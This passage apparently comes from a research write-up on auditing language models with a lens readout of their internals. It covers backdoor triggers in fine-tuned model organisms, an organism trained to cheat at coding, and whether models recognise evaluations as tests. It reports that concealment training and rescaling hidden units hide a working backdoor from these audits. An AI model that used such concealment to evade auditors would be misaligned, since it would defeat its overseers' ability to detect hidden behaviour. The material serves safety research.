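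The same thing happened when the researchers searched for the triggers by looking for the words that the fine-tuned weights respond to most. For three kinds of backdoor, a trigger word came first or second, but it also ranked high in the controls because they had learned to detect it too. To find out whether a candidate is a trigger, an auditor has to put it into ordinary prompts and see what the model does.

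The coding organism had no control like this, since its baseline was not trained on the documents about cheating. The absence of "trick" and "fraud" from the baseline's readouts therefore can't rule out the kind of false alarm that refusal words produced. Even the matched controls have a limitation, as the researchers point out, because a model innocently fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce "whale" too.

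### When the word doesn't appear

Suppose a model reads that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and neither "false" nor any similar word appears in the readout. The model may have accepted the statement, or it may doubt it in a way that the lens misses. If $p$ is our initial probability that the model doubts the statement, $s$ is the chance that the word appears when it does, and $f$ is the chance that the word appears when it doesn't, then

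$$P(\text{doubt} \mid \text{no word}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Take $p = 0.5$ and $f = 0.05$. If the lens shows doubt 90% of the time when it is present ($s = 0.9$), the missing word lowers the probability of doubt from 50% to about 10%. If $s = 0.2$, the probability only falls to 46%, and the auditor has learned almost nothing. An auditor can estimate $s$ with a model organism, but only for that organism's property and the positions tested. Other evidence could help settle a particular case, such as a probe trained on true and false statements, or the model's answer to a question about how to get from the Colosseum to the Eiffel Tower.

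The Anthropic researchers met this problem when they gave the lens to an automated auditor, a language model that investigates transcripts. In one transcript, a user writes in English about drinking vodka alone at 3 a.m., and Opus 4.6 replies in Russian. The auditor had to judge whether the model already represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka". It found nothing related to Russia in the readouts and answered no, but the natural-language autoencoders had indicated that the model did. On this transcript, the auditor scored 6.0 out of 10 with the lens and 9.9 with the autoencoders.

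The lens may not have been at fault, because the benchmark's correct answers came from earlier work with the autoencoders. The auditor also saw only the top 25 words from a single layer. On four of the six transcripts, the auditor did about equally well with either tool.

Results on known evaluations can be just as ambiguous. Ten of 16 evaluation suites for Opus 4.6 had higher average scores for "fictional" and "simulation" than real conversations on Claude.ai did. The model may not have recognised the other six as tests, or it may have represented them in other terms. People may also discuss a lot of fiction with Claude, which would raise the scores for real conversations.

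Training can also hide a backdoor's words from the readout. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compared the two models' average activations on ordinary text, as well as their weights. In the activation comparison with the J++-lens, the highest-ranked whale word for the classical-music backdoor fell from 40th to 2,694th in the concealed version, although the backdoor worked about as often as before (on 80% of prompts about classical music, against 79%). Comparing weights has a different weakness. Rearranging and rescaling the hidden units of the model with the code-string backdoor leaves its output exactly the same but moves the highest-ranked whale word from 1st to 101st. The activation comparison still ranked it 2nd.

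The lens did best where narrow training had tied one subject to every relevant prompt, and much worse at identifying which prompts a single model had recognised as tests. Results of the first kind are weak evidence of how often the lens would miss properties of the second kind. A better lens might not help either, because the Anthropic researchers expect that a model could carry out a well-practised misbehaviour without using the J-space at all.
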